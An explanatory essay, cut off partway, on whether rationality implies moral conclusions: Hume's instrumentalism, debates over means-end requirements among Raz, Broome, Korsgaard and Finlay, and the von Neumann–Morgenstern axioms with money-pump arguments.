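# Does Rationality Tell You What to Want? Instrumental Rationality, Epistemic Rationality and Moral Conclusions

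## What is being asked, and what do the two kinds of rationality mean?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a rational person, who believes what the evidence supports and acts sensibly on those beliefs, must also come to accept certain moral conclusions or want certain things. Some think that a perfectly rational person could want anything. Others think that at least some moral failings are failures of reason, much as a contradiction is.

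Ruth and Carl read the same reports about a famine. They agree on how many people are starving, what a donation buys and how much of the money never reaches the victims. They are equally good at weighing evidence and planning. Ruth gives a tenth of her income to famine relief, while Carl gives nothing because he doesn't care whether these strangers live.

The philosopher Peter Singer would tell Carl that he is acting wrongly. Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* sets out Singer's principle that we ought to prevent bad things when we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. A passer-by who sees a child drowning in a pond should wade in, even if it ruins his expensive shoes, and Singer thinks people who could give to famine relief are in much the same position. If Singer is right, has Carl made a mistake of reasoning, or only a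 moral one? And if caring about strangers is optional, does Ruth reason any better than he does?

Carl isn't making a factual mistake, such as thinking that aid never arrives. He also isn't failing at a goal of his own, as he would be if he wanted the famine to end but did nothing to help. So whatever is wrong with Carl lies in what he wants, or in some moral belief that he lacks.

### Believing well and choosing well

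Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founding writer of the community around the website LessWrong, defines both kinds of rationality in *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* Epistemic rationality is systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs, and instrumental rationality is systematically achieving one's values. Academic philosophers draw nearly the same distinction. A Harvard course handout, *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), quotes the philosopher Thomas Kelly, who says people show epistemic rationality when they believe what their evidence strongly supports and refrain from believing what it makes improbable, and instrumental rationality when they take the means to their ends.

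Epistemic rationality means forming and revising beliefs in the way the evidence supports, in the hope that they will be accurate. *Which Reasons? Which Rationality?* (Fogal and Worsnip, 2021) illustrates the difference between accuracy and evidential support with two cases. A customer orders a gin and tonic, and the barman hands him a glass of petrol that looks and smells like one. He believes, falsely, that it is gin, but he has reasoned perfectly well. Someone else finds a glass in a mechanic's garage, reeking of petrol, and irrationally believes that it holds gin.

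Each kind of rationality has a formal standard. For belief it is probability theory, in which the probability of two things together can never exceed the probability of either one alone. Yudkowsky gives the example of people who rate "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz" as likelier than "Bill plays jazz". They have made an error, whatever Bill is like. For choice the standard is decision theory, which in its usual form tells an agent to pick the action with the highest expected utility:

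EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does a, and U(o) is how much the agent values that outcome. Suppose Ruth and Carl both think that giving £100 has a 0.9 chance of feeding a family for a month. Ruth values the family being fed at 50 and keeping the £100 at 10. Giving is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45 to her, so she gives. Carl also values the money at 10, but he values the family being fed at 0, so he keeps it. Both have followed the rule with the same probabilities, and they differ only in U, which the rule takes as given.

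Instrumental rationality need not be selfish. Yudkowsky points out that an agent's values include everything the agent cares about, including other people, so Ruth is as good an instrumental reasoner as any miser. He also warns against settling a dispute by definition. If we defined "rational" to exclude anyone who ignores a famine, Carl would not count as "rational", but we would not have learned whether he had reasoned badly.

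### Wanting something for its own sake

Carl wants a bus ticket because he wants to see his sister. His wish for the ticket is an instrumental preference, a preference for something because of what it leads to, and he would lose it if a neighbour offered him a lift. If he wants his sister's company for its own sake, that is a final preference. Philosophers also call final preferences "ends" or "intrinsic desires". New information often changes instrumental preferences. If Carl learned that his employer promotes generous people, he might start giving to famine relief without caring any more about the starving than before.

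Instrumentalism is the view that instrumental rationality is the whole of practical rationality, so that no final preference is irrational in itself. People usually trace the view to David Hume. Way (2012) points out in *Rationality, instrumental* that, on this view, it is not always rational to be moral. A morally required act may serve none of the agent's ends, in which case refusing to do it isn't irrational.

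The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the starker example of a madman whose strongest intrinsic desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that he can do so by pressing a button. He ought to press it if what people ought to do depends on what they most want. But if it depends on what is valuable independently of anyone's wants, he ought not to, even though pressing the button fits his desires and beliefs perfectly.

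### Coherence, and something more

The madman is coherent, and philosophers call coherence among an agent's own beliefs, intentions and preferences structural rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) illustrates a failure of it with someone who intends to shop for groceries today, believes that she must get on her bike now to do so, and doesn't intend to get on the bike. We can see that something has gone wrong without knowing whether the shopping is worth doing.

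Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons or evidence one has, which requires more than having attitudes that fit together. Someone who bets his life savings on a horse race may have coherent attitudes, but he is still being unreasonable.

Fogal and Worsnip illustrate the difference with two brothers, Tom and Tim. Each believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but Tom believes that he himself can't fly, while Tim believes that he can. Tim is less rational in one way, because two of his beliefs defy the evidence and only one of Tom's does. But he is more rational in another way, because his beliefs are consistent and Tom's aren't.

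Philosophers disagree about whether both deserve the name. John Broome reserves "rationality" for coherence, while Fogal and Worsnip argue that there are two genuine kinds. Opinion also differs between subfields. Nearly all epistemologists count ignoring one's evidence as irrational, according to the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, but the coherence-only view is much more popular among philosophers who write about action. This matters for Carl because philosophers dispute whether ignoring starving strangers, as he does, breaks any rule of rationality, whereas most already accept that ignoring the evidence does.

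### Reasons, and whether morality is there to be discovered

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, belief or attitude. It need not be what motivates the agent. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), a finance minister has a normative reason to tax sugary drinks, which is that the tax will reduce child obesity. A corrupt minister might have this same reason but introduce the tax because her husband sells low-sugar drinks.

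Some reasons plainly depend on what a person wants. Dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go, because Ronnie likes to dance, but it may be a reason for someone who hates dancing to stay home. A categorical reason would apply to a person whatever they want. If the strangers' hunger gives Carl a reason to help even though helping would serve nothing he cares about, that reason is categorical.

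Philosophers disagree about whether a person can have reasons that don't depend on their existing motivations. Bernard Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation connects it with motivations they already have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* calls this position internalism about reasons. Externalists reply that a feature of the situation can make an action worth choosing before the person has any motive for it, and that reflecting on that feature can create a new motive.

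A different question is whether moral claims are true at all, and in what way. Moral realism is the view that some of them are true independently of anyone's attitudes. On this view, torturing prisoners for fun would be wrong even in a society where everybody enjoyed the spectacle. There are several ways to deny it:

- Expressivists hold that someone who calls torture wrong is expressing an attitude, such as disapproval, and isn't describing a fact.
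- Kantian constructivists hold that there are binding practical principles, but that they bind us because we commit ourselves to them in willing anything at all.
- Error theorists hold that people who make moral claims do mean to state facts, and that there are no such facts.

A constructivist can therefore reject realism and still think that Carl is irrational.

### Three conclusions that people run together

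"Reason shows that Carl should give" could mean any of the following.

1. It is true that Carl morally ought to give.
2. Carl has a normative reason to give.
3. Carl, if he is rational, will want to give.

Obligations, reasons and motives are easy to conflate, but inferring one from another needs an argument. Someone could accept both Singer's principle and Williams's account of reasons. She would then say that Carl acts wrongly but has no reason to act otherwise. Having a reason does not guarantee a motive either, since people read another hour of a mystery novel while judging that they ought to get back to work. A motive also does not establish an obligation. A moving photograph could make Carl want to give without showing that he was obliged to.

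The case of Carl is ambiguous on just this point, because it fixes only his factual beliefs. One version of Carl denies that he has any duty to the starving. Another says, "Yes, I ought to help, and I don't care." If this second Carl understands what he is saying and means it, he is an amoralist: someone who understands moral claims and is not moved by them. Whether there could be such a person is controversial. Motivational internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it, at least in a rational agent. If it is true, the second Carl is either insincere or irrational. (Despite the name, this is a separate doctrine from Williams's, which concerns what reasons people have and leaves open what their moral judgements do to them.)

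### Three senses of "imply"

"Implies" can also mean several things in the claim that rationality implies morality. On the strictest reading, the rules of rationality alone entail morality. Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should drop, but they can see that he can't reasonably keep both, even if they know nothing else about him or about taxation. If rationality entailed morality in this sense, Carl's indifference would conflict with something else in his mind, and one could show him the conflict without telling him anything new about the world.

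Evidential support is a weaker relation. Belief in astrology can be coherent, but it is unreasonable because of the evidence against it. Someone with very different evidence might reasonably hold it. If the evidence supported a moral conclusion in this way, a coherent person could still reject it, but would be unreasonable to do so.

The remaining reading is psychological, that people become kinder as they learn to think more clearly. This causal claim could be true even if no moral claim were true. It could also be false even if morality were purely a matter of logic, because people can see what follows from their views and remain unmoved.

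Members of the LessWrong community have argued about this question while somewhat mixing its different readings. Jonah Sinick's post *To what extent does improved rationality lead to effective altruism?* discusses the movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. It distinguishes the claim that rational people choose and carry out their good works better from the claim that rationality strengthens the wish to do good works at all. Sinick is less sure of the second claim. He suggests that clear thinking may raise people's emotional well-being and so their empathy, and that some people do reason their way to caring about strangers as much as themselves, but he doubts that more accurate beliefs are the cause.

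The comments under the post are blunter. One commenter calls rationality and altruism "orthogonal", meaning that neither determines the other, and adds that clear thinking would serve a genocidal racist's goals just as well. Another considers altruism a subset of rationality as long as the social contract is useful, because people who are decent to others live in a more trusting society and share in its benefits. That argument supports an instrumental preference for decency, but Carl could accept it all and still care about nobody. A third commenter observes that such a contract may not extend to strangers on another continent.

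### The two routes

There are two main ways to argue that rationality has moral consequences. The instrumental route starts from what the agent already wants. Its defenders look for something that would commit even Carl to moral rules. This might be a requirement that his preferences be consistent, the gains he makes from other people's cooperation, or something he must accept in order to act at all. If they find it, Carl's indifference is a mistake by his own standards.

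On the epistemic route, if moral claims can be true and evidence can bear on them, people who follow the evidence should accept some moral conclusions whether they like them or not, just as they should reject creationism. Carl's mistake would be a false belief about what he owes to strangers, or the lack of a true one. But to claim that Carl would start giving once he corrected this mistake, a defender of this route also needs to argue that the change in his beliefs would change what he wants.

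## Why is instrumental rationality said to serve only the goals an agent already has?

The usual answer comes from David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40; book 2, part 3, section 3), he argued that no desire is contrary to reason in itself. A man who preferred the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger would not be unreasonable, and neither would someone who chose his own ruin to spare a stranger some slight discomfort. If Hume is right, Carl makes no mistake of reasoning in being indifferent to the famine, and Ruth is no more rational than he is for being generous.

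### Hume's argument

Hume reasons roughly as follows.

1. We use reason to discover what is true and what is false.
2. Only something that represents the world can be true or false, because to be true is to match how things are.
3. Passions, which is Hume's word for desires, aversions and emotions, don't represent anything. An angry man is simply in a certain state, as he is when he is thirsty or more than five feet tall.
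4. So a passion can't be true or false, and can't conflict with reason.

Hume allows that we loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a false belief. The belief may be about what exists, as when a man is afraid because he mistakes the cat downstairs for a burglar. Or it may be about what causes what, as when someone with a cold takes a pill that does nothing for colds. In both cases the fault lies in the belief, and Hume thinks the passion gives way once we see the error. Suppose a man prefers the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger. If he imagined that he would survive, we could correct him. But if he understands exactly what he is choosing and still prefers it, Hume has no further grounds for calling his preference unreasonable.

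Step 3 looks false as it stands, because anger is usually directed at someone and Carl's desire to see his sister is about his sister. Modern followers of Hume therefore tend to drop the claim that desires represent nothing and rely instead on what philosophers call direction of fit. The idea goes back to an example in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. If the man has butter on his list but buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's notes.

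We ought to change our beliefs, like the detective's notes, when they don't match the world, but desires are like the shopping list and don't have to match it. If Ruth believes the famine is over, news that people are still starving should make her drop the belief. If she wants the famine to be over, the same news is no reason to stop wanting it. Likewise, the man who prefers the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger isn't mistaken about any fact merely because he has that preference.

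This shows that a desire can't be false, but concluding that it can't be irrational also requires step 1. Step 1 is much more contentious, at least if it means that the only errors of reason are errors about truth. If someone intends to spend all of Tuesday in Leeds and all of Tuesday in Paris, neither intention is true or false, but most people would still say he is being irrational. A Humean can reply that he must have a false belief about what is possible, but it isn't obvious that this is all that has gone wrong.

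Step 1 also proves more than most of Hume's followers want. Suppose a woman has a toothache, wants above all to be rid of it, knows that only the dentist can help, and doesn't go. She has no false beliefs, so by Hume's argument she isn't being unreasonable either. Finlay notes in *Against All Reason* that Hume never says outright that people may ignore the means to their ends, but that his claims plainly imply it. Instrumentalists think that the woman is irrational and the man with the finger isn't, but they can't get both verdicts from Hume's premises.

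### Two claims that sound alike

Almost by definition, means-end reasoning supplies no final ends. Ruth reasons, "I want these people to eat, a donation would feed them, so I'll donate." Without the initial want, nothing follows about what to do. The expected utility formula likewise takes the values U as given.

Instrumentalism adds that there is no other kind of practical rationality, but this doesn't follow from the fact that means-end reasoning takes an agent's goals as given. Deductive logic also takes its premises as given. An astrologer can argue validly from the position of Mars, yet belief in astrology can still be unreasonable, because we assess premises by the evidence. Instrumentalists and their opponents disagree about whether ends can be assessed in a similar way, and describing how means-end reasoning works can't settle that.

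Some distinguished writers move from the claim that reasoning about means can serve any goal to the claim that goals are beyond rational criticism, with little argument. Bertrand Russell wrote in *Human Society in Ethics and Politics* (1954) that reason means choosing the right means to an end one wishes to achieve, and that it has nothing to do with the choice of ends. If Russell is defining the word, we learn how he uses it, but Carl may still have made some other kind of error. The economist Herbert Simon, in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), called reason "a gun for hire" because reasoning needs premises and can't produce its own. But reasoning about facts also needs premises, and Simon would hardly have said that all factual premises are equally reasonable. The LessWrong commenter who observed that clear thinking would serve a genocidal racist just as well was right about planning, but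 he too needs a further argument to show that the racist's ends are beyond rational criticism.

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, suspects that instrumentalism also appeals to people because they want a kind of rationality that fits easily into the world as the physical sciences describe it. He adds that animals seem to pursue goals without being able to reflect on whether to have them, which makes means-end rationality look basic and any other kind optional. Raz thinks this is a mistake about humans. We can deliberate about whether and how to satisfy even our appetites for food and sex, so our reasoning about means is part of a more general ability that also covers ends.

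Sobel (2005) gives a simpler explanation in *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet*. Experts agree more often about whether an argument is valid than about whether its premises are true. Similarly, we agree more about what someone should do given certain ends than about which ends are worth having. We can find the question about means easier without holding any theory about science. This difference in agreement is a good reason to ask anyone who calls Carl irrational for an argument, but not a reason to think that no such argument is possible.

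### Jo and the cleaver

Many instrumentalists also hold that an agent's ends give her reasons to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on structural rationality reconstructs an argument for this view, which Stephen Darwall attacked in *Impartial Reason* (1983). The argument is that it is irrational not to intend what you believe to be the means to your ends, so if you don't intend the means, you are failing to respond to your reasons, and therefore your reasons depend on your ends.

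The entry adapts an example of Darwall's to show what this argument implies. Jo has decided to murder Jay as violently as she can. She believes that this requires a cleaver, but she doesn't intend to use one. Jo is clearly irrational in some way. But if the argument is sound, she has a strong reason to use the cleaver, simply because she decided on a violent murder. Philosophers call this "bootstrapping", and it is implausible for beliefs too. John Broome points out that if believing something gave you a reason to believe whatever follows from it, every belief would support itself, because every proposition entails itself.

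Darwall rejects the step from irrationality to reasons. He thinks that Jo's attitudes fail to cohere, which is a fault whether or not she is ignoring any reason. Broome and others have made this more precise by asking how much of the means-end requirement falls within the scope of the word "requires". Write I(x) for "Jo intends x", B for "Jo believes that M is necessary for E", and R(…) for "rationality requires that …". There are two readings:

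Narrow scope: if I(E) and B, then R(I(M))

Wide scope: R(if I(E) and B, then I(M))

Jo intends to kill Jay and believes that this calls for a cleaver. On the narrow reading, it follows that rationality requires her to intend to use the cleaver. On the wide reading, this doesn't follow, because the requirement applies to the whole conditional. Rationality only forbids her to have that intention and belief without intending to use the cleaver. She can comply equally well by intending to use it or by deciding not to kill Jay.

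Most people will think the wide reading is better on this point, but Jo could also satisfy it by wishful thinking, if she stopped believing that cleavers are especially violent merely because she doesn't feel like using one. Its defenders answer that a separate rule forbids basing beliefs on such grounds. Schroeder (2005), in *Instrumental Mythology*, finds a similar problem even with giving up the end. If you promise to help a friend move house and he releases you, you no longer have to help, but you haven't kept the promise. Dropping an end seems to him like being released, whereas taking the means is like keeping the promise, and the wide reading treats the two alike.

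Neither reading settles whether Jo should want to kill Jay. Both instrumentalists and their opponents can accept the wide reading. An instrumentalist can add that Jo is not irrational in any other way, while an opponent can add that she has overwhelming reason not to kill Jay, so she should restore coherence by giving up the goal.

Raz argues that the wide reading still allows bootstrapping if the requirement is supposed to give Jo a reason. In Schroeder's example, you ought to buy a gallon of milk and the shop stocks two brands. It doesn't follow that you ought to buy brand A, since brand B would do. But you do seem to have a reason to buy brand A and a reason to buy brand B, though no reason to buy both. By the same reasoning, if Jo has a reason to either drop her plan or intend to use the cleaver, she has a reason to intend to use the cleaver.

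Broome objects that reasons don't work like this. You have a reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon, and you could do so by eating the lunch in front of you or by killing yourself, but you have no reason to kill yourself. Raz's reply to critics, *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005), suggests that perhaps you do have such a reason, but one too weak to be worth mentioning. This is awkward for Raz, because a Humean can say exactly the same about Jo. Raz reports that Broome has since taken a safer position by no longer claiming that requirements of rationality supply reasons. On that view, Jo is incoherent, but nothing follows about what she has reason to do.

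Schroeder, a Humean, thinks that people with terrible ends may really have reasons to pursue them, though extremely weak ones. If someone tells you that you have a reason to eat your car, the claim sounds false. It sounds a little less mad once they explain that the car contains your recommended daily allowance of iron, and that this is about as poor a reason as there could be. Schroeder's explanation is that we normally mention reasons only when they are worth considering, so we hear "there is a reason" as "there is a reason worth considering". The same habit may explain our confidence that an aspiring axe-murderer has no reason to sharpen his axe.

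Very weak reasons can't explain what is wrong with Jo, though Schroeder may be right that our intuitions about these cases are unreliable. We ignore countless trivial reasons every day, including the reason to eat our cars for their iron, without being irrational, whereas Jo's state of mind is clearly irrational. So even a Humean who accepts these reasons seems to need a coherence requirement as well.

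### Korsgaard on why the requirement can't stand alone

Christine Korsgaard argues in "The Normativity of Instrumental Reason" (1997) that there can't be a requirement to take the means to our ends unless there are also requirements about which ends to have. If she is right, instrumentalism is unstable, because it includes the first requirement but excludes the requirements about ends that the first depends on.

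Korsgaard's argument depends on what it is to have an end. Finlay recounts her example of a woman who resolves to overcome her fear of roller coasters but, when the moment comes, walks away in terror. If a person's end is whatever she most wants at the time, then the woman's end is now to get away, and walking away achieves it. On that view, nobody could ever fail to take the means to their end. To say that the woman has gone wrong, we must say that riding was still her end even though she most wanted to get away. Korsgaard thinks this makes sense only if the woman had committed herself to riding as something she had reason to do.

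Other critics of Hume argue more modestly that the requirement to take the means to your ends can't come from your desires, because it applies to you whatever you want. A Humean might reply that everyone has a general desire to take the means to their ends, but we would think someone who lacked that desire irrational rather than exempt from the requirement. Once we have accepted one requirement that doesn't depend on desire, we can't dismiss all others simply because they don't depend on it either.

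A Humean can answer Korsgaard by distinguishing commitment to an end from approval of it. Sobel describes someone who thinks it is crazy to go to a certain party, decides to go anyway, and then forgets to take the beer he should bring. He has made a practical mistake, though he never thought the party was worth going to. If this state of mind is possible, having an end requires some sort of resolve that can survive contrary desires, but not a belief that the end is worthwhile, let alone a true one.

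James Dreier, in "Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality" (1997), answers the more modest point by making a limited concession. He grants that the means-end requirement doesn't rest on a desire, but he thinks it is a special case. Imagine a woman who doesn't accept it. We can't help her by giving her a new desire to follow the rule, because she would have to accept the rule already in order to act on the desire. No motive of any kind could guide her. We can't say anything similar about a rule of helping strangers, since someone who ignores that rule can still act on her other motives perfectly well. Dreier's Humean thus has a principled reason to accept one requirement and ask for a separate argument for any other. He has, however, given up Hume's own view that reason requires nothing of us but true beliefs. (Korsgaard also tries to derive morality itself from what it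 takes to be an agent, which is a much more ambitious project.)

### Finlay on whether anyone can break the rule

Finlay agrees with the rationalists that a rule of reason about means and ends would have to hold independently of our desires, but he concludes that there is no such rule. A genuine rule of reason, he says, must be possible to break and reasonable to expect anyone to follow. He considers several formulations and argues that each fails one of these conditions.

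Finlay arrives at roughly this rule: if you intend an end and believe that an action is necessary for it, either intend the action or stop intending the end. He limits the rule to ends that people actually intend to bring about because similar rules about desires are unreasonable. "Do whatever is necessary to get what you desire" is easy to break, but it would tell Finlay to steal a sapphire ring if he wanted one for his wife and could get it no other way, when the sensible thing would be to give up on the ring. A rule to either take the necessary means or stop desiring the end is also unreasonable, because someone who values world peace, and believes that the only way to achieve it is to slaughter half the world's population, doesn't have to stop valuing peace.

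Finlay argues that nobody can break this rule, because it is just part of what the word "intend" means. Suppose someone intends to spot a kitten in a dark room to avoid stepping on it, and believes he must turn on the light to do so. Intending to spot the kitten involves aiming at whatever he thinks he must do to spot it, so he is already aiming to turn on the light. If he isn't, he doesn't really intend to spot the kitten. Turning on the light will also startle the fish, but he doesn't intend that, because startling the fish is not how he gets to see the kitten.

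People often seem to break the rule, and the standard example is a smoker who is determined to quit but lights another cigarette. Finlay replies that if the smoker means to quit eventually, one more cigarette is compatible with his goal. If he has resolved never to smoke again from this moment, he abandons the resolution when he lights up, whatever excuse he gives himself. Similarly, the woman walking away from the roller coaster no longer intends to ride it. Korsgaard would say that willing an end also commits a person for the future, so a past resolution can still bind her. But Finlay supposes that as a child he resolved never to make his own children eat vegetables, and never consciously changed his mind. He isn't irrational when he now makes his daughter eat hers.

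Raz thinks this kind of argument works only for very simple ends. If I make no move towards the glass on my desk, and feel no conflict about it, drinking from it now probably isn't my end. But most ends involve a range of attitudes and behaviour over time. A smoker who has paid for a course, thrown away his lighter and feels wretched about the cigarette in his hand looks like someone who still has the end of quitting but is failing to pursue it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a compromise view that people can be incoherent in this way, but not while they are both fully aware of it and have no disposition to change. That would explain why such cases are so hard to imagine, while still allowing that people can break the rule of instrumental rationality.

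Finlay's argument also covers only necessary means. Suppose two charities would each feed the family Ruth wants to help, one for £100 and the other for £200. She would rather keep the difference, but she picks the more expensive one for no reason. She intends the end and a means of achieving it, yet she has chosen badly by her own standards. Finlay says he would extend his argument to rule out even this, but he doesn't do so there.

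A Humean can accept either result. If Finlay is wrong, there is a means-end rule, and the Humean can use Dreier's defence of it. If Finlay is right, instrumentalism is strictly false, because practical rationality can't consist in an instrumental requirement that doesn't exist. But this doesn't help anyone show that Carl is irrational, since on Finlay's view there are no commands of pure reason.

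### Raz on whether it is a separate kind of rationality

Raz starts from reasons that don't depend on what people want. In one example, Annabel has a two-year-old child but cares only about her career. She has a reason to feed the child, and it would be absurd to deny that she has a reason to buy the food. So people can have reasons to take the means to ends they don't have. Having murder as a goal, however, gives a would-be murderer no reason to buy poison. On this view, whatever makes an end worthwhile gives us reason to pursue the means to it, and having the end generally adds no further reason.

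Raz still has to explain what is wrong with people who neglect the means to worthless ends. His example is a woman who has resolved to buy a car, knows that she must make an offer, and has no intention of ever making one. Raz thinks that her ability to deliberate and act is malfunctioning, but he denies that there are any special standards for means and ends. Suppose one teacher cares about teaching well and believes that this requires writing detailed comments on essays, but is too weak-willed to write them. Another believes that she ought to care about teaching well but, through the same weakness, does not care. Since the fault is the same in both, Raz sees no reason to call only the first a failure of "instrumental" rationality. He calls the idea of a separate instrumental rationality a myth.

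Schroeder objects that functioning properly is surely worth something. If so, the murderer has at least some reason to function properly, and so, by Raz's own account of how reasons transfer, some reason to take the means to murder. Raz replies that an ability can be valuable even if some uses of it are not. It is good to be able to hear, but it doesn't follow that there is something good about hearing every noise. According to the later *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz's doubts turned out to be special cases of Niko Kolodny's wider worries about whether we have to be coherent at all.

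Humeans have two replies to Raz. First, he openly assumes that some reasons don't depend on our ends, which Humeans deny. They will say that Annabel, however badly she is behaving, may have no reason to feed her child unless doing so serves something she cares about. Second, Sobel says that his own kind of Humean view is about reasons, not about how well people deliberate, so Raz's remarks about malfunctioning don't affect it.

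The other reply grants that the two teachers share a fault and points out that each is failing by her own standards. Sobel suggests that we could widen "instrumental rationality" so that it requires adopting the ends one thinks one should adopt. He compares failing to do this to invalid reasoning, and having the wrong view of what is worthwhile to starting from a false premise. Raz dismisses this as playing with words, and the widened notion is indeed no longer only about means. Under it, someone could be irrational for lacking a final preference, which instrumentalists say is impossible.

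If Carl says, "I ought to care about these people, and I don't," he resembles the teacher who believes she ought to care about her teaching, and on Raz's view the same weakness may explain both failures to care. If he sincerely denies that he ought to care, he does not fail in this way, and to show that he is irrational, we would have to show that his denial is irrational.

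## Does consistency limit what an agent can want?

Carl's denial that he owes strangers anything may be consistent with everything else he thinks and wants. Instrumentalists hold that no final preference is irrational in itself, but most accept that preferences can be irrational in combination if they conflict. If consistency were demanding enough, it might leave only a few things a person could rationally want, and perhaps rule out indifference to the starving.

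### The four axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known account of consistent preferences in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Their account concerns preferences between prospects, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. One prospect might be a donation with a 0.9 chance of feeding a family and a 0.1 chance of enriching a thief, and another might be keeping the money for certain.

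Write X ≿ Y for "the agent likes X at least as much as Y", X ≻ Y for "the agent prefers X to Y", and pX + (1 − p)Z for a chance p of getting X and otherwise Z. In a common modern form, the axioms are:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two prospects, so X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect into both sides never reverses a preference. If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for any p above 0.
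- Continuity: nothing is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when we can give every outcome o a number u(o) such that

X ≿ Y if and only if Σ P(o | X) × u(o) ≥ Σ P(o | Y) × u(o)

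In the earlier example, we used Ruth and Carl's utilities to work out what they would do. The theorem lets us work out utilities from preferences instead. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), you prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. You are indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok must be 3/4. We could also set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, which would put Bangkok at 4, because the choice of scale is arbitrary, as it is with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

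The theorem doesn't show that people have such numbers in their heads, that the numbers measure happiness, or that anyone ought to obey the axioms.

### The money pump

The usual argument for Transitivity is that people who violate it can be "money-pumped". In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a university dean in 1955 who has offered someone a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The candidate prefers A to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), and B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C), because each time he gets more prestige for only slightly less money. But he prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. The dean lets him swap contracts for a bribe of $20, which we can count as one unit.

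| | Contract he holds | Units paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | A | 0 |
| After swapping A for C | C | 1 |
| After swapping C for B | B | 2 |
| After swapping B for A | A | 3 |

The candidate is back where he started, three units poorer, and the dean can offer him the same swaps again. He preferred each swap, even at its price, to keeping what he had. Yet he has paid for something he could have kept for free, which is a bad result by his own standards.

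Critics often reply that he would refuse to trade if he foresaw the scheme. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, calls this the foresight response. The candidate knows that if he ever holds B, he will pay to get A back. Swapping C for B would therefore leave him with A after paying three bribes, and he would rather keep C. So he pays one bribe, takes C and stops. He has no reason to complain, because he prefers C at that price to A.

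Gustafsson answers with a scheme that works even on someone who knows the whole scheme in advance. The dean first offers to take $20 and leave the candidate with A. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers to swap his A for B for free, and if he refuses that too, to swap it for C for free. The candidate reasons backwards from the last offer. He would accept C there, so at the middle offer he would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first offer he is therefore choosing between B and A minus $20. He prefers A minus $20, so he pays, although he could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

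He could escape by resolving to refuse every offer and sticking to it. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) grants that nobody could then exploit him, but argues that rationality doesn't require this resolve, because rationality governs actions one at a time. To keep his resolution when the last offer comes, he has to turn down C even though he prefers it to what he has.

One can also question whether being exploitable proves anything, since most of us will never meet such a dean. Gustafsson replies that whether you are rational can't depend on whom you happen to meet, so your preferences are already irrational if they would force you, in some possible situation, to pay for what you could keep for free. This seems right about the candidate, but a critic may reject this assumption about rationality.

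The other axioms are at least as controversial. Someone may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think she can lack a view, and so violate Completeness, without being irrational. Gustafsson finds a money pump against people with such gaps in their preferences, but it only permits them to make the losing trades. For Continuity, he has only something close to a money-pump argument. Others reject expected utility theory because they think it treats cautious people unfairly, or because it handles infinite value badly. If these critics are right, consistency rules out even less than the axioms do, so their objections don't help to show that Carl is irrational.

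### A selfish man, an impartial woman and a lover of acorns

Suppose that Carl is entirely selfish, Ruth is entirely impartial, and Edna cares only about how many acorns people have collected. Here is how much each values three things that could happen to Carl's £100.

| Outcome | Carl | Ruth | Edna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl keeps the money | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The money feeds a family | 0 | 50 | 0 |
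| The money buys a sack of 2,000 acorns | 1 | 1 | 2,000 |

If all three rank prospects by expected utility, they satisfy every axiom. Expected utilities are ordinary numbers, so one can always compare them, and "at least as large as" is transitive.

We can test Independence by replacing each of two outcomes with a half chance of that outcome and a half chance of feeding the family. Carl preferred keeping the money to buying acorns by 10 to 1, and after the change he still prefers it by 5 to 0.5. Ruth had the same preference by 10 to 1, and still has it by 30 to 25.5. Edna preferred acorns to Carl's keeping the money by 2,000 to 0, and still does by 1,000 to 0. For each agent, the change halves both original values and adds the same amount to each, so it can't reverse their order.

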